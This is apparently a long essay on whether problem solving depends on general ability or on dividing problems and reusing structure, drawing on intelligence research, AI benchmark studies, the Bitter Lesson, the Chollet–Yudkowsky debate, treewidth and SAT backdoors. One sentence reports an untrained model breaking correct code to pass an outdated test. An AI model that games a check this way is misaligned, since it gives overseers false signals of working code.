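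Thomson's account should appeal to anyone who thinks problem solving depends on a library of abstractions. In his account, a person with more of the small mental processes does better on nearly everything, just as a solver with more abstractions would.

A third explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child learn to reason, and better reasoning helps the child learn new words. Van der Maas and colleagues model this with equations that ecologists use for species that benefit each other. In the model, each ability has its own limit, unrelated to the others, yet adult abilities end up positively correlated. The simplest version predicts exactly the correlations that a single general factor would produce.

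Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies at the start improved more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a general factor did. The evidence from younger children is less certain. A 2026 study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren seemed to support mutualism, but a reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputes that reading.

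Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, defend a modern version of Thomson's theory in which some processes matter much more than others. The processes that control attention are involved in a great many tests, though no process is involved in all of them. Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. If someone has a 90% chance of coping with a puzzle's spatial demands and a 50% chance of coping with its attentional demands, their chance of solving it is 45%, and no amount of spatial skill will raise that above 50%. On this theory, weak attention holds a person back on nearly everything, even though no single general ability exists. A good method might still help, for instance by having the person write down what they would otherwise need to keep in mind.

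### One number for 179 models

Scores on different AI benchmarks are correlated too. The research group Epoch AI ranked models on a set of benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Correlations were nearly as strong between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, as between those from the same field.

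*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, should score about 17%, while GPT-5, at 2.65, should score about 93%.

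Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of 6,802 possible scores because most models had been tested on only a few of the benchmarks, but one number per model still predicted those scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. It also correlated with a measure not used in the fit, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

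The fit does not show that models have a single underlying ability. Ho and colleagues used one number for each model's ability for simplicity, and they acknowledge that it cannot fully describe a model. Some models depart from their predicted scores in consistent ways. Claude models do better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do the opposite.

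Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. In Epoch AI's data, the general factor captured about half the variance. A weaker second factor mostly separated Claude models, which were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, from the rest. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and the benefit hadn't spread to advanced mathematics.

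Progress over time also inflates the correlations, because a model from 2025 will do better than one from 2019 on almost any test, whatever the reason for the improvement. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor in a large collection of scores seemed to be a proxy for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns accounted for size separately.

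This result doesn't refute the argument for general ability, because size is a property of the solver. But a larger network may simply hold more patterns. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found a common factor in 591 models but preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. They saw little sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, separate from the use of acquired knowledge.

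Researchers disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, another team found three in language models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Krakauer found that a single factor accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between early 2023 and March 2024, and for 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived that September, though the second figure comes from only four models. The factor doesn't seem to be human g. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to put people on the same scale as models, which was difficult because some benchmarks that are hard for models are trivial for people.

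### Software skill from office work

An experiment can test for a deep common cause more directly than correlations can, by training a model on one kind of work and measuring whether it improves at another. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained an open Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks, which involved work such as spreadsheets, calendars and web research but no software engineering.

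The model rarely got far enough on the office tasks to learn from its own successes, so in training it first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. The model then made its own attempts, and its reward for each was the share of the task's requirements it met. On 40 office tasks kept out of training, its success rate rose from 10% to 27.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects, the rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

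Ritchie and colleagues explain the transfer by describing long tasks as nested loops. The agent sets a goal, acts, updates its understanding of the situation and checks the result against the goal. If a goal is too big to act on, the agent divides it into smaller goals, each with its own loop. Deciding which of a company's software subscriptions to cancel, for example, involves finding the contracts, working out who uses what and comparing prices. An agent can do each part sensibly and still fail. If it converts all prices to monthly costs, it may overlook an annual contract that renews next week.

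On this account, the model got better at choosing the right subgoal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, remembering the larger goal and checking its work. In one office task, the untrained model had to build a course schedule using only second-year courses. It noted that one statistics course broke this rule, then added it while fixing an overloaded semester. The trained model followed the rule. In one of the software tasks, the untrained model wrote correct code and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test, while the trained model left the code as it was.

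Broader measures from the software tasks support the same conclusion. The trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. It also reread less material.

Both sides can claim this result. A believer in shared structure can point out that office work and software engineering turned out to have the handling of goals and subgoals in common, which is decomposition. A believer in general ability can reply that nobody programmed this structure. The model learned it in training and then did better at work for which nobody had prepared it, which is a gain in general ability by the definition used here.

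The experiment can't show whether the gain required greater ability or only a better method, because the untrained model never received the same habits as written instructions. If telling it to run the tests and reread the requirements had produced the same gain, a method would have been enough. The result also comes from one model and one training run. Ritchie and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and the model may have picked up some of its better habits by imitating Kimi.

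### The bitter lesson

Seventy years of AI research allow a broader comparison between improving the solver and supplying it with structure. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes them. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can use as much of it as anyone can supply.

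His first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Early computer vision programs searched for edges and cylinders, but researchers later replaced these methods with neural networks that learn what to look for.

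*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. A model with 104 billion adjustable numbers set out its reasoning clearly and checked its own answers only when trained with a specially designed reward, but a model with a trillion did both without one.

Sutton argues against structure that people build in by hand, so his argument weakens only the part of the case for libraries that relies on people writing them. The chess machine of 1997 was itself an explicit procedure. DreamCoder, which finds its own abstractions by search and learning, is close to what he recommends, since he wants agents "that can discover like we can".

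In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues against Sutton that the successful systems still depended on human ingenuity, which had only moved elsewhere. Networks that label images owe much of their success to a design that treats an object the same wherever it appears in the picture. People built that in, and a network that had to learn it would need vastly more computation. People also choose and label the training data. Sutton concedes part of this in his essay, noting that modern vision networks keep "certain kinds of invariances".

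Estimates by Ho and colleagues give Brooks some support. They find that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. On their central figures, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total gain. But most of these methods are presumably better ways of training models in general, which Sutton would not count as built-in knowledge of a problem.

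A more direct challenge to Sutton comes from physics. If he is right, the advantage of built-in structure should shrink as systems grow. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and some networks have this symmetry built in. These networks kept their advantage as scale increased. But the symmetry is exact and its form is known, which is rare outside physics and mathematics.

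Other critics limit the lesson's scope. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) accepts it where data are plentiful and conditions stable, but argues that simple methods with expert knowledge do better where data are scarce or conditions change. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson without this restriction but still recommends specialized systems. It argues that developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. If so, the lesson supports using more computation, but not necessarily building a more general solver.

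Sutton doesn't think today's language models fulfil his lesson. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, the host says Sutton considers them a dead end because they cannot learn on the job.

### More attempts or a larger model

Someone with a fixed budget can often choose between a small model that makes many attempts and a large one that makes few. The better choice depends on how hard the problem is. If attempts are independent, each succeeds with probability q, and a verifier recognises a correct answer, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

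Suppose a large model costs twenty times as much per attempt as a small one. On an easy problem, the small model succeeds half the time and the large one 90% of the time. To have at least a 90% chance of solving it, the small model needs four attempts and the large one needs one, so using the small model costs a fifth as much. On a hard problem, the small model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the large one once in ten. To have the same 90% chance, the small model needs 2,302 attempts and the large one needs 22, which cost as much as 440 of the small model's. Using the large model therefore costs about a fifth as much. If the small model has no chance of solving a problem, more attempts won't help.

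In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that on mathematics problems where a small model already had some success, extra computation at the time of answering could help more than using a model about fourteen times as large. On the hardest problems the extra computation helped little, and using it for training instead worked better.

Since then, developers have trained models specifically to reason at length, which has moved the crossover a long way. Ho and colleagues rate o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at 2.29 when it reasons at length, and GPT-4.5, a much larger model without that training, at 2.09. In their data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But these models differ in training as well as in time spent on each answer, so their scores don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. OpenAI's o3 allows a cleaner comparison because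 the same model was scored twice on ARC-AGI-1. With about a hundred times the budget, it missed half as many puzzles. Claude Opus 5, a later and more able model, missed far fewer still.

Proponents of decomposition can rightly reply to this arithmetic that the chance q depends on how the problem is posed. Suppose the hard problem has ten steps and the small model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting all ten right in one attempt is 1 in 1,024, close to the figure above. If a verifier can check each step separately, the model needs an average of only two attempts per step, or twenty in all. The large model keeps its advantage when nobody can find such steps, when no verifier can check them, or when the small model almost always fails one of them.

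### Civilisation and the chimpanzee

In 2017, Chollet and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how much a better solver could achieve. Chollet had written an essay on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and so on. Chollet thought this was impossible because no individual mind does most of its own problem solving. Civilisation solves hard problems, he argued, and a brain is one part of that system, along with books, computers, mathematics and other people.

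Chollet concluded that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, and he gave two main pieces of evidence. The first is that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing and with a language of perhaps 5,000 words, and would have achieved little by modern standards. The second is that people with exceptionally high IQs don't usually solve the great problems of their time.

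Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* that these arguments prove too much. A chimpanzee is also part of a larger system and depends on its surroundings, but humans still became far more capable than chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that nobody can reach the Moon. Similarly, the achievements of the cleverest people don't show the limits of what a mind can do, because all human brains are close variants of one design.

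Chollet had also argued that general intelligence cannot exist, citing a theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the world doesn't present all possible problems equally often, and illustrated generality with coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Another starts with no opinion and learns from the flips. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a one-in-six chance. Given a few hundred flips, it does nearly as well as the first predictor on that coin, and far better on most others. A person is more general still, and will notice when a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. This defence of general ability depends on the same assumption as the argument for libraries, that the world is full of recurring structure.

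The chimpanzee comparison shows that a library is useless to a solver who can't read it. It is less helpful for judging whether a solver who can read needs greater ability to solve harder problems, because humans and chimpanzees differ in both brains and culture. Chollet compares people today with people 10,000 years ago, who had much the same brains but a different culture. The difference in what they can do is enormous. Yudkowsky notes that someone from 1517 would not recognise the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. This example fits Chollet's case better than Yudkowsky's own, because people's knowledge changed between 1517 and 2017 but their brains did not.

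The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains great influence, but rejects the claim that science advances at a steady rate. He thinks science is speeding up because people use each advance to make the next, as when quantum physics led to better computers, which then helped physicists. He expects this acceleration to continue mainly through better tools and understanding rather than simulated geniuses, though he grants that a large, fast simulated population of even average people would also speed up discovery.

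Yudkowsky's best evidence that ability can outdo an accumulated library is from Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system, used none of that knowledge, and within three days of playing against itself it was far stronger than any human player. Yudkowsky adds that Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. AlphaGo Zero, however, had the exact rules of Go and could tell with certainty who had won each game. This gave it a perfect verifier for millions of attempts, whereas someone looking for a new law of physics has to wait for experiments.

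## Which problems can be divided

In the earlier arithmetic, the small model caught up with the large one because the problem had ten steps that a verifier could check one at a time. Not every problem has such steps, and whether it does depends on the problem rather than the solver. Computer scientists have worked out much of the mathematics of dividing problems, and some of their results limit every solver, however able.

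### Small parts and narrow interfaces

A solver might have to find the highest-scoring setting of forty switches, each on or off. There are 2^40 possible settings, about 1.1 trillion. If the score is the sum of two parts, each depending on a different group of twenty switches, the solver can find the best setting of each group separately. That takes 2 × 2^20 trials, or about 2.1 million.

Now suppose that b of the forty switches affect both groups' scores, and that the rest divide equally between the groups. The solver has to search both groups again for each setting of the shared switches, so the number of trials is 2^b × 2 × 2^((40 − b)/2) = 2^(21 + b/2). It doubles with every two extra shared switches. With ten shared switches the solver needs 67 million trials, and with twenty it needs 2.1 billion. With 38 it needs 1.1 trillion, as many as it would take to try every setting of all forty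 switches.

A good division has small parts with narrow interfaces between them. It also has no more parts than necessary, because someone has to describe each part and put the answers together.

Narrow interfaces also explain the difference between solving a subproblem and merely making progress. Someone thinking of buying an old house could spend a day mulling it over and end up with many impressions that are hard to pass on. If they instead ask a surveyor whether the roof is sound, the surveyor may spend all day inspecting it, but the buyer needs only the one-word answer.

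The length of the answer is an imperfect guide, though. If two translators each take half of a long book and agree on names and terms, joining their translations takes almost no effort, even though each is half a book long. A safer measure is the total effort of stating the parts, solving them, repeating any work they have in common and combining the results.

### Systems that almost come apart

Few real systems divide cleanly into independent parts, but many nearly do. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls such systems nearly decomposable. Its example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between cubicles within a room let through more. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. In the short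 run, each room behaves almost as if the others didn't exist. In the long run, it responds only to the others' average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

Simon uses a square table to list how strongly each cubicle affects every other. In a nearly decomposable system, the large numbers form blocks, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small ε. He writes that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems have such a table, and fewer still if ε must be very small. Yet he finds nearly decomposable systems everywhere in nature and society, from molecules to company departments.

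Simon explains this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units at a time. Simon estimates that if the phone rings on average once per hundred parts, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. By a fuller count, Tempus places a part about 2.3 million times per finished watch and Hora 1,170 times, so the ratio is nearer two thousand. Simon infers that complex things made of stable units are common because they have had time to evolve.

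He also raises the possibility that complex systems without such units exist but people fail to notice or understand them. If so, the problems that science has solved make the world look more divisible than it is.

### Knowing when a part is right

Narrow interfaces don't help if the solver can't tell when a part is finished. Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind search takes 5 × 10^19 tries on average, half of 100^10. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. Each dial's correct setting is independent of the others with or without the fault, but without the clicks the solver can't test one dial at a time.

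If only the finished program has a test, a language model writing it must get every part right without testing the parts separately. Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, separate this difficulty from the difficulty of finding the parts. Their formula calculates the chance of solving the whole problem as a sum over all correct divisions. Each division contributes the probability that the model proposes it multiplied by the probability that the model then solves all its parts, so a division that the model never proposes adds nothing, even if its parts are easy.

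Wolf and colleagues also argue that when one model writes all the parts of a program in the same text, the parts interfere with each other. If material about one part adds random noise to the work on another, as they assume, the single model's disadvantage compared with separate models grows exponentially with the program's length. Their tests on small, older models supported the assumption. For such models, a narrow interface has a second benefit because it keeps out distracting material.

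### The price of ignoring weak links

When a system is only nearly decomposable, the solver can ignore the weak links between its parts. *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations* (Marengo, Dosi and colleagues, 2000) examines the drawbacks of doing so. One of its examples is aircraft design, where a more powerful engine can make the aircraft worse unless the designers also adjust the wings.

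Suppose an aircraft's current design scores 5, the new engine with the old wings scores 3, the old engine with new wings scores 4, and both changes together score 9. A team that changes one component at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 5. With forty such choices, testing every combination takes about 1.1 trillion trials. Settling each choice separately takes at most about 80, but the search may stop at a poor design. As a compromise, Marengo and colleagues recommend keeping the strongest links inside the parts and cutting the rest. This makes the search much faster but no longer guarantees the best answer. Someone who needs only a good aircraft should usually accept that, but a mathematician can't accept a proof that is nearly correct.

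### Forty switches in a row

There is another way to avoid 1.1 trillion trials besides dividing the switches into groups. Suppose the switches stand in a row and only neighbours interact. Each of the 39 neighbouring pairs has a table of four scores, one for each way of setting the two switches, and the total score is the sum of the scores the pairs get from their tables.

The solver goes along the row and writes down two numbers at each switch: the best total so far with that switch off and the best total with it on. To move to the next switch, the solver checks the four ways of setting the current switch and the next one, adds the score of each to the matching earlier total, and keeps the better result for each position of the next switch. The whole row takes 39 × 4 = 156 checks. The solver then picks the higher of the last two totals and traces back the choices that led to it. The interface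 between the finished part and the rest is two numbers, no matter how long the row is.

If every switch interacts with every other, there are 780 pairs, and two numbers are no longer enough. The best position for the twenty-first switch may depend on all twenty before it, so the solver needs a separate total for each of the 1,048,576 ways to set those twenty. The number of totals doubles with each further switch, and by the last one the method saves no work over trying every combination.

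Even when all the switches interact, there is a fast method if the tables only mark pairs of positions as allowed or forbidden. The solver turns one switch on and follows the consequences, since each forbidden pair may force another switch, which may force more. If no contradiction appears, the solver can keep all these settings for good. If one does, the solver tries the same switch off, and if that also fails, the problem has no solution. Wide interfaces rule out one kind of division, but the problem may have other structure that helps. No known method is fast for all problems whose tables contain scores.

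### Treewidth

Treewidth extends the idea behind the row to other patterns of interaction. The solver puts the variables into overlapping groups and connects the groups in a tree, a network without loops. Any two variables that interact must appear together in at least one group, and all groups that contain a given variable must form a connected piece of the tree. The width of this arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one. Treewidth, written w, is the smallest width of any such arrangement. For the row, the groups are the neighbouring pairs and w = 1. When every pair of the forty switches interacts, one group must contain them all and w = 39.

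Given the best arrangement for n yes-or-no variables, a solver can work through the tree in roughly n × 2^(w + 1) steps. For the row, this gives 160, close to the exact 156. For forty variables, it gives 81,920 when w = 10, about 84 million when w = 20, and 44 trillion when w = 39, which is more steps than trying every setting would take.

The formula also shows that a problem can be hard to divide even if each variable has only a few neighbours. Ten thousand switches in a row take about 40,000 steps. If the same switches are arranged in a 100-by-100 grid, each has at most four neighbours, but the treewidth is 100 and the method takes about 2.5 × 10^34 steps.

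Finding the best arrangement is also a hard problem. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proof that the answer is yes. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for solving everything in NP. Deciding whether a network has treewidth at most a given number is NP-complete. *Treewidth is NP-Complete on Cubic Graphs (and related results)* (Bodlaender, Bonnet and colleagues, 2023) shows that this remains true even when every variable interacts with exactly three others.

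When w is small and fixed, though, an algorithm can find the best arrangement in time proportional to n, although that time rises steeply with w. Faster algorithms guarantee only a width of at most 2w + 1. If w is 10, the width they find can be 21, and solving the problem then takes 2,048 times as many steps as it would with a width of 10. Leibniz's complaint about Descartes therefore has a modern counterpart, since a problem may be easy to solve once it is divided well, even though a good division is hard to find.

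### A few variables that unlock the rest

Some problems look impossible to divide until the solver fixes a few variables. The main evidence comes from satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the solver has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, or show that no choice works. Engineers translate many practical problems into this form, including checks of software and computer chips. SAT is NP-complete, and in 2011 the fastest method with a proven guarantee needed about 1.308^n steps for n variables and clauses of three items. For 250 variables, that is more steps than there are nanoseconds in the Sun's lifetime (Gaspers and Szeider, 2011, *Backdoors to Satisfaction*). Yet ordinary SAT programs were already solving practical formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

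*Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) defines a backdoor as a set of variables that, once set correctly, let a fast method finish the problem. A backdoor is strong if every setting of its variables leaves an easy problem, so a strong backdoor of k true-or-false variables divides the original problem into 2^k easy ones. In a formula for planning deliveries, with 6,783 variables and 437,431 clauses, Williams and colleagues found a backdoor of 12 variables, which have only 4,096 possible settings.

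The solver still has to find the backdoor variables, and there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, too many to try. Williams and colleagues prove that a solver that restarts at suitable times takes polynomial time if its rule of thumb picks a backdoor variable with at least some constant probability and the backdoor grows only with the logarithm of n. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) explains informally that restarts help because the solver spends more time looking for a quick route to an easy problem and less time deep in an unpromising part of the search. In this account, an easy solution depends on the problem's structure, but the solver also needs a little skill, in the form of the rule of thumb, to find it.

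A backdoor should be measured by its number of variables, not by their share of the formula, because even a tiny share can have a huge number of settings. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) describes formulas padded with easy extra variables. If a hard formula with 100 variables is padded to a million, the original 100 are a backdoor that anyone can find. They make up 0.01% of the total but still have 2^100 settings. One of the formulas that Williams and colleagues tested had a backdoor of 53 variables out of 8,704, or 0.6%, and those 53 variables have about 9 × 10^15 settings.

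Random formulas generally don't have small backdoors. *Substructure in SAT* (Williams, 2013) presents a theorem that the smallest backdoor of a sufficiently dense random formula, for two standard fast methods, almost always contains a fixed fraction of all its variables. Williams leaves open why practical formulas are different. One suggestion is that engineers produce them by translating already regular designs in a very regular way. That would support the view that real problems share structure, but only for problems that people have built or described in an orderly way.

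Fixing variables can also reveal a structure close to a tree. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (2026) concerns formulas whose large treewidth becomes small after the solver sets a few variables, because clauses that are already satisfied can be removed. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues, 2026) settles a long-open question about finding such variables. If setting k variables is enough to leave a formula without loops, which means a treewidth of 1, the paper's algorithm finds them in time proportional to the length of the formula. The constant is roughly 2^(2^k), so k has to be tiny. For k = 5 it is already about 4 billion, even before allowing for constants in the exponent. For a remaining treewidth of 2 or more, the paper shows that a comparable exact algorithm very probably doesn't exist, although approximate ones do.

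### Why SAT programs succeed

Backdoors may not be the main reason that SAT programs work. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) report in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that the size of the backdoor is only weakly related to the running time. For formulas that have no solution, they suggest a different kind of division, which they call a proofdoor. The program works through the formula in chunks, and after each chunk it keeps only a summary of what it has learned about the variables that later chunks share, much as the solver of the row kept two numbers.

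They prove that a formula has a short proof if its summaries are short, its chunks have a simple internal structure, and each clause in a summary depends on only a few clauses in the one before. An idealised SAT program can find that proof. But the choice of chunks matters. For formulas that check whether two arithmetic circuits always agree, one natural division forces exponentially long summaries, while a different division of the same formula gives a short proof. Even deciding whether a given set of chunks meets the conditions is NP-hard.

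Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested the idea on 766 circuits. They used a SAT program to check whether each circuit could reach a faulty state after 1 step, 2 steps and so on up to 100, which produced a family of increasingly long formulas for each circuit. Running time grew in proportion to formula length for 333 families, faster but not exponentially for 268, and exponentially for 148. Treewidth did not distinguish the easy families from the hard ones, but the size of the summaries did. In most easy families that Zhang and colleagues could analyse, the summaries stayed short and the program learned their contents chunk by chunk. In the hard families, the sampled summaries grew exponentially. Many of the checks ran out of time, especially on the hard families, so the comparison is incomplete.

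Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the clauses of easy formulas and the items inside each clause, and reversed the meaning of a few variables. The underlying problem was no harder or easier, and a good division still existed, but the program became worse at finding it and took 738% longer on average.

What the experiment shows about treewidth is less clear. Zhang and colleagues call the treewidth of these formulas small, and note that a method built around it would take time proportional to length on every family. Singh and colleagues classify formulas of the same kind as having large treewidth. Both can be right if the width is large but doesn't grow with the formula's length. For example, at w = 100, the factor 2^101 would make such a method useless even on the shortest formula.

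### Limits that apply to every solver

Suppose four closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. If all sixteen ways of filling the boxes are equally likely, opening one box gives no information about the others, so no order of opening them is better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready published general versions of this result in 1997 as the "no free lunch" theorems. They showed that all search methods that never repeat a candidate do equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

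Chollet used the theorem to argue against general intelligence, but it is an equally strong argument against decomposition. If each of the 1.1 trillion switch settings had its own unrelated score, neither dividing the problem nor any amount of ability would help. The theorem does not establish how much structure real problems have or who can find it.

Other problems divide into small steps, but apparently not into parts that many solvers can work on at once. One example is working out the output of a logic circuit. A single worker can easily go through a million gates in order, but if each gate needs the result of the one before, extra workers just wait. In contrast, many helpers can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on.

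This circuit problem is P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a solver can answer in polynomial time. If a reasonable number of workers could divide up even one P-complete problem and finish in very few rounds, the same would be possible for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, though nobody has proved it isn't. A thousand agents might finish such a problem only slightly sooner than one, while a faster solver would help directly.

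A long task need not be sequential, however. In the Towers of Hanoi, move number m shifts disk 1 if m is odd, disk 2 if m can be halved exactly once, disk 3 if it can be halved exactly twice, and so on. The pegs the disk moves between can also be worked out from m. A million helpers could therefore each write down a different move of the twenty-disk solution without talking to one another.

As of December 2026, no one has proved whether P equals NP. If they are equal, one fast method solves all of SAT, and, as Williams observes, every satisfiable formula has a backdoor of size zero relative to that method. Most experts expect the two classes to differ. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reprints a passage in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that such a difference would limit all ordinary digital computation, and plausibly human brains as well. Greater speed alone doesn't overcome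 exponential growth. If a problem takes 2^n steps, a solver a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

Smaller improvements on the worst case are possible. Many theorists had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that SAT with clauses of three items needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bilyk and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it with an algorithm that takes 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the result changes the theory of hard problems but probably not how people solve them in practice. If the constant hidden in the O is 1, the new algorithm beats the older guarantee of 1.308^n only for formulas with more than 2^550 variables, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

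These results all concern the worst case, which may be nothing like the problems people have. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions an exact solution for 85,900 locations and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A solver can also choose an easier version of a problem, accept a small chance of error, or change the surroundings, as warehouse owners do when they put markings on the floor for robots. So a proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't show that a particular case needs a more able solver, or that such a solver would succeed.

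### What division can remove

Of the four sources of difficulty, division reduces search the most. When interfaces are narrow and the solver knows where they are, dividing the problem can reduce 1.1 trillion trials to 156 checks without any increase in the solver's ability.

Division rarely reduces the number of steps. The twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, still takes 1,048,575 moves. But division can stop errors from accumulating if something checks each part. Hora places slightly more than 1,000 parts per watch, and his effort grows roughly in proportion to the size of the watch, while Tempus's grows exponentially.

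Coupling limits both savings. A better division or a small backdoor may show that a problem is less coupled than it looked. But if every good division has wide interfaces, dividing the problem only shifts the work to communication between the parts, where people or AI agents may also lose some of it.

The theory helps least with novelty, because treewidth, backdoors and summaries all start from variables that someone has already chosen. Marengo and colleagues suggest that changing how a solver represents a problem may be more powerful than dividing it, as it is in the nine-dot puzzle.

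## Small steps and ordinary programs in place of a stronger model

Language models often fail at long tasks even when they have the right method, so they are a good test of whether checking each part can stop errors from accumulating. Researchers have tried to help models without making them more able, either by giving them one small step at a time and correcting errors along the way, or by handing part of the task to an ordinary program.

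### The collapse at eight disks

Much of this research responds to a finding about the Towers of Hanoi. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They were tested on four puzzles that can be enlarged a piece at a time: Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, a block-stacking puzzle and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. A simulator checked every move.

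On small puzzles, non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size every model's success rate fell to almost zero. Near that size the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

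On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall abruptly at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. This is weaker evidence of a collapse in reasoning than it seems, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model follows the correct rule and gets each move right 99% of the time. It will solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Its results would fall sharply on a graph even though its rule and its accuracy per move stayed the same.

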